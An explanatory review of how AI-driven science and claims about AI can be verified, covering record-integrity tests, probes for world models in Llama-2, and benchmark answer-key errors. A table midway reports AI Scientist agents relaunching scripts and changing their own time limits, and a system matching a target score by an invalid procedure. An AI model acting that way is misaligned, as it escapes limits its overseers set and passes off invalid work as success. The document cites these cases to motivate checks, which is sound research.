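Luo tested whether XScientist detects damaged or inconsistent records. Luo started with 20 real runs of a simple machine-learning experiment on a public breast cancer dataset, then made six copies of each run and planted a different fault in each copy, giving 120 faulty records. The faults were altered code, an altered score, missing code, a value of the wrong type, a loop in the experiment history, and a link to an experiment that didn't exist. For each type of fault, each XScientist check caught either all 20 examples or none. None of the methods in the table rejected an undamaged record.

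| Method | Kinds of fault caught, out of six |
|---|---|
| XScientist: format of the records | 1 |
| XScientist: structure of the history | 4 |
| XScientist: hashes | 3 |
| XScientist: rerunning the experiment | 2 |
| XScientist: all checks together | 6 |
| Ordinary Git | 6 |
| A hash of every file | 6 |

XScientist needed several checks because each can miss some problems. When Luo added a line to the code that only prints a message, rerunning the experiment gave the same score and did not reveal the change, but the hash check detected it.

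Ordinary Git did just as well overall, but it compared each faulty copy with an intact original that Luo had kept elsewhere, while XScientist used only the hashes and links inside the faulty copy. Someone who receives a record from a stranger may have no original to compare. XScientist could also report what was wrong, such as an experiment listed as its own predecessor, while Git reported only which file had changed and also flagged harmless formatting changes. Luo did not test whether the more specific reports help human reviewers. Luo also designed the faults, so the results don't show how well XScientist would find errors that arise naturally.

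Luo states that a matching hash shows only that the contents agree with the record, not that the experiment took place or that the measurement was valid. This is the more important limit, and it applies to Git too. Someone who controls the whole system could invent a consistent history and compute new hashes for it. Samsonau's proposal faces the same difficulty, because it would let researchers work privately and release the full history with their conclusions, and Git allows them to rewrite a private history before anyone else sees it.

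### Checking the steps from question to conclusion

In *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science*, Twist, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take to trust the conclusions as well as the records. They divide a study into six stages and give a documented failure of an AI system at each stage. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

| Stage | Documented failure | What a check would need |
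|---|---|---|
| Intent | Google's AI co-scientist proposed plausible hypotheses that did not always address the question | A statement of the question and its scope to compare with later decisions |
| Experimental design | A system matched the target accuracy of about 0.89 with the wrong procedure and a different subset of the data | Rules about data and controls that software can check |
| Implementation | Agents rebuilt experiments with the right general goal but invalid operations | Tests based on the intended scientific method |
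| Execution | Agents in a system called The AI Scientist relaunched scripts and changed their own time limits | Limits that the agent cannot change |
| Evidence | AI models made substantial errors when they read numbers from scientific figures | Links from each number to its source, and checks on units and ranges |
| Claim | Agents gave explanations in particle physics that contradicted their own results | Links from each claim to its evidence, and a search for contradictions |

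Anyone who compared only the final numbers would have taken the 0.89 result as a successful reproduction, despite the departure from the intended procedure. A full record would contain that departure, but to find it, someone would still have to write down the intended procedure precisely and compare the record with it.

Twist and colleagues also want checks on the transitions between stages. If the research question calls for a control group, for example, both the experimental design and the code should include one. Checking each stage separately isn't enough, because an agent could write flawless code for an experiment that no longer answers the original question.

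They also take up the test oracle problem, starting from the relation checks that software engineers already use. They acknowledge that finding scientifically meaningful relations can require considerable domain expertise, and that when a test fails, it may be hard to tell whether the software, the data or the method is at fault. They therefore want domain scientists to define the properties and software engineers to build the checks.

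Most of this is still a plan. Twist and colleagues intend to catalogue failures across disciplines and then build a benchmark of reproducible cases, including ones where an agent reaches the right answer by an invalid method. Like Samsonau, they do not cite Liem and Demetriou.

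## Claims about AI as the test case, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Liem and Demetriou applied their proposal to claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can handle many kinds of task rather than the few it was built for. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer et al., 2024), which they wrote with their Delft colleagues Patrick Altmeyer and Antony Bartlett, cites the 2023 proposal by name. The four researchers point out that open-source projects often refuse to merge code until it passes tests, and they want claims about AGI to pass strong hypothesis tests in the same way. They argue that the null hypothesis, or default assumption, should be that a system's output reflects patterns in its training data, and that anyone who sees signs of AGI should have to show otherwise.

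Liem and Demetriou think AI researchers need this discipline because people readily see human qualities in machines and favour evidence for what they already believe. In a 1944 experiment they cite, people saw human stories in the movements of simple shapes. Companies and researchers also gain from strong claims.

### A map inside a language model

Their main example is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark studied Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the activations for each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts each place's latitude and longitude from weighted sums of its activations.

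They chose the probe's weights using some of the places and tested it on the rest. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On places around the world, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.91. When plotted, the predicted locations formed a recognisable world map.

In their first abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". They soon revised it to say that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model" and that further investigation is needed. Neither abstract mentions AGI, so the example fits the title of Altmeyer and colleagues' paper only loosely.

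The first version had already reached a large audience. Gurnee had announced "a literal map of the world" in a post on X, which the blog New Savanna reproduced in *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *muddles about models* (2023) that the post had 1.6 million views and rising.

The correction did not reach all readers. A preprint listing on a Kavli meetings website still carries the first abstract. On the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, the summary *LLMs Represent Space and Time* states, directly above the revised abstract, that the work supports "literal world models". A 2024 anatomy paper, *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, reports that Gurnee and Tegmark proposed that Llama-2 models could be considered world models. Other researchers quote the revised wording, and these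 few examples cannot establish whether the original or revised wording is more common.

The preprint server keeps both versions under separate numbers, so the history is as open as Liem and Demetriou want. But nothing alerts people whose websites and papers rely on the old version. The same gap left the ivermectin meta-analyses without a warning.

### Coordinates from an untrained network

Altmeyer and colleagues wanted to show that a probe can find a map in a neural network that has learned nothing. They took Gurnee and Tegmark's list and kept the 4,217 places in countries that were then in the top ten of FIFA's football ranking. For each place, they gave a small network 490 random numbers and ten data values, including noisy versions of the place's latitude and longitude. The network had 400 neurons with random weights, and they never trained it.

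They fitted a linear probe to the neurons' activations for 3,374 places and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 843. The predictions were imperfect but recognisably informative, although the team published a map without a score. The probe works because each of the 400 neurons computes a different random mixture of the 500 columns, and a regression can combine these mixtures to cancel much of the noise and leave the coordinates.

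This is a useful warning that a successful probe may recover only what the researchers put in, but it is a poor match for Llama-2. Each noisy coordinate was half the true value plus half a random error, and the error was typically at most 5 degrees, or about 550 km north to south. The places were spread from Argentina to France, so the input nearly determined the true coordinates. Llama-2 received only a name, such as "Lyon", which does not include a latitude.

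Altmeyer and colleagues argue that Llama-2's training text, which included Wikipedia, very probably contained coordinates or facts closely related to them. That is plausible, but Llama-2 would then have learned the locations in training, whereas their own network was untrained. A fairer control would feed the language model's input directly to the probe.

### Fairer controls

Two researchers ran such controls in 2026. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted locations from short runs of letters in each name, which carry some information because, for example, names ending in "-shire" are usually English. This reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. Garg calls this the floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

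(probe's score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

For a probe that scores 0.91, this gives 0.30 ÷ 0.39, or 77%. Llama-2's activations therefore contain much more information about world geography than the spelling of the names does. The result does not hold for places within New York City, which Gurnee and Tegmark had also tested. There, the letters alone scored 0.33 and the smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.22. The largest scored 0.36, which is within the floor's margin of error. Many of the New York names include a borough or a number that helps locate the place.

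Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used fixed word vectors as a more demanding control. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near a word, and it is the same in every sentence. Names from the same region tend to appear near similar words. Places further east, for instance, had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising". Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe. A second control used one fixed vector for each place's Wikipedia entry, so that two places with the same name had different vectors.

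| What the probe used | R² for places worldwide |
|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors (Barenholtz) | 0.50–0.59 |
| Letters in the name (Garg) | 0.61 |
| Fixed vector for the right Wikipedia entry (Barenholtz) | 0.79 |
| Llama-2 activations (Gurnee and Tegmark) | 0.88–0.91 |
| The place's true country and nothing else (Barenholtz) | 0.96–0.97 |

In the last row, which matters most for the word "map", a predictor given only each place's country beats Llama-2 by putting the place at that country's average position. A high R² on this dataset therefore mostly reflects putting places in the right country. Within countries, the latitudes predicted from Llama-2 correlated with the true ones at 0.35, compared with 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent from the fitting, every method did worse than guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark had noticed a similar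 limit when they withheld single countries. Their probe could place a country relative to others but had memorised absolute positions.

Barenholtz concludes only that accurate probes cannot establish that language models have world models, not that the models lack them. Gurnee and Tegmark had also found single neurons that tracked location or date without being trained to, and took this as very strong evidence that the model uses the information. But this too is a correlation. Their revised wording, "basic ingredients", fits the later results much better than "literal world models".

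### Inflation in prices and in birds

In their second experiment, Altmeyer and colleagues examined whether a successful probe shows understanding. They used FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve as hawkish, dovish or neutral. Economists call a statement hawkish if it favours high interest rates to control inflation, and dovish if it favours low ones.

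The team recorded the model's activations for the Federal Reserve's sentences, reduced each layer's activations to 128 numbers, and fitted probes to predict inflation and interest rates at the time. They always tested a probe on dates later than those used to fit it. The probes predicted about as well as a simple forecast based on each indicator's own past values.

They then invented 40 sentences, ten for each of four topics: rising prices, falling prices, rising numbers of hawks and falling numbers of doves. One reads "The number of hawks is at all-time highs." The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices or more hawks and lower inflation for those about falling prices or fewer doves, though the effect was somewhat smaller for hawks and doves.

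This works like the relation checks that software engineers use when they have no test oracle. Nobody knows exactly what inflation rate a sentence about rising prices should produce, but the number of hawks does not affect consumer prices, so the hawk sentences should leave the prediction at its baseline.

Altmeyer and colleagues call it a "Parrot Test", after the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns without understanding them. The model passes if the probe responds only to sentences about prices. If the probe responds to sentences on every topic, the model may only be repeating patterns. Altmeyer and colleagues would treat a pass only as a reason to keep investigating. Programmers treat a passed test the same way, since it rules out only the faults somebody thought to test for.

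The idea is good, but this version of the test has several bugs:

- The rising birds were always hawks and the falling birds always doves, and the model's developers had fine-tuned it to separate hawkish from dovish sentences. The probe may have responded to the species. Sentences about rising doves and falling hawks would have checked this.
- Many bird sentences copied the Federal Reserve's phrasing, with talk of bringing numbers "back to target", and some contained the word "inflation". One, "Their levels are expected to rise further", does not mention birds at all.
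- The team wrote half the sentences and chose the other half from ChatGPT's suggestions, after sorting those suggestions by the probe's own predictions. If they favoured the top of the list, they exaggerated the effect.
- Ten sentences per topic are too few to establish statistical significance, as they acknowledge.

A more basic problem is that a linear probe returns a number for every input, even one to which the question doesn't apply. As a baseline, the team averaged the probe's predictions for thousands of samples of random noise. Since the probe is linear and the noise averages zero, this average is its prediction when every input is zero. Almost any real sentence will move the prediction away from that baseline, so even a model that understood economics perfectly could fail the test.

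The fault may thus lie in the probe and not in the model. FOMC-RoBERTa's activations might clearly distinguish prices from birds, but fitting a probe only to the Federal Reserve's sentences did not require it to use that difference. The team could have checked for the difference by fitting a second probe to tell the two topics apart, or by including irrelevant sentences when they fitted the first. The experiment shows that a probe's success on familiar sentences is weak evidence of understanding, but it cannot show that the model lacks understanding.

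Barenholtz suggests a related test for geography, using places that are not where one would expect from their names and neighbours. Paris, Texas, would be a natural choice.

### Changing the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark's map put some North American cities in the Atlantic. Marcus relayed a question from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asked whether the model's answer would depend on the misplaced position if someone asked it for the distance from one of those cities to another. If not, Davis argued, the model is not using the map. Gurnee and Tegmark had called such experiments the natural next step, but had acknowledged that their models struggled with basic spatial questions unless they reasoned in several steps, which made the experiments difficult.

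Researchers can test whether a model uses information in its activations by changing them and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas did this in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) with a model that another team had trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The model's turns were legal 99% of the time, but when the other team reconstructed a street map from its output, the result was a tangle. That team concluded that the model was very far from having learned the true map.

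Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn reached the destination in at least one case. The model's errors came instead from storing thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. On long and unusual routes, it can confuse one intersection with another and make a turn that would be legal somewhere else.

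The taxi model was trained only on routes, so this result doesn't establish how Llama-2 uses its geographic information. But it shows that a failed test can mislead as badly as a successful probe. The taxi model had a good map, but failed a reasonable test of its output because it sometimes failed to track its position on that map.

Beckmann and colleagues recommend that researchers stop asking whether a model has a world model and instead test separate abilities, such as representing streets, tracking position and heading for a goal. This resembles the small reviewable parts of the 2023 proposal. It also addresses a complaint by Altmeyer and colleagues that "world model" is vague and that AI papers never state what result would count against their claim, which makes it impossible to write a test for the claim. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) cite them on both points in *Stop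 treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Altmeyer and colleagues also judged AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved olympiad geometry problems, to be still far from AGI. They were judging the systems of early 2024, and AI has since moved well beyond those. Their demand for tests doesn't depend on that judgment, because more capable systems produce more claims to check.

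In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. It is a real test oracle, because it gives the same result whoever wrote the proof and anyone can rerun it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, but reading a statement is usually far quicker than checking a long proof. If a proof comes without code that Lean can check, mathematicians have to find any errors themselves.

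According to Altmeyer and colleagues, Google DeepMind claimed that AlphaGeometry had reached a milestone towards AGI. A proof checker could confirm all of the system's geometry proofs, but it could not settle that claim, because it cannot test what a proof shows about the system that wrote it.

### An exam that changed after publication

Most claims about AI rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key. The key is the test oracle, and it can be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, asks difficult questions from many disciplines. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked part of the exam and reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*).

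The exam's makers have revised the set of questions since its release. Correcting errors improves the benchmark but changes what a score means. Suppose the answer key to a 100-question exam is wrong on 20 questions. A model that answers everything correctly scores 80%. If the makers remove the 20 bad questions, the same model scores 100% without having improved. A model that scored 90% on the original exam must have matched some of the wrong answers, which might mean that the key had leaked into its training data.

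Published scores are easy to misread for this reason. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. A newer model's score on a revised version is not directly comparable, because the two models answered different sets of questions. A direct comparison would require running both models on the same version of the exam, with the same tools.
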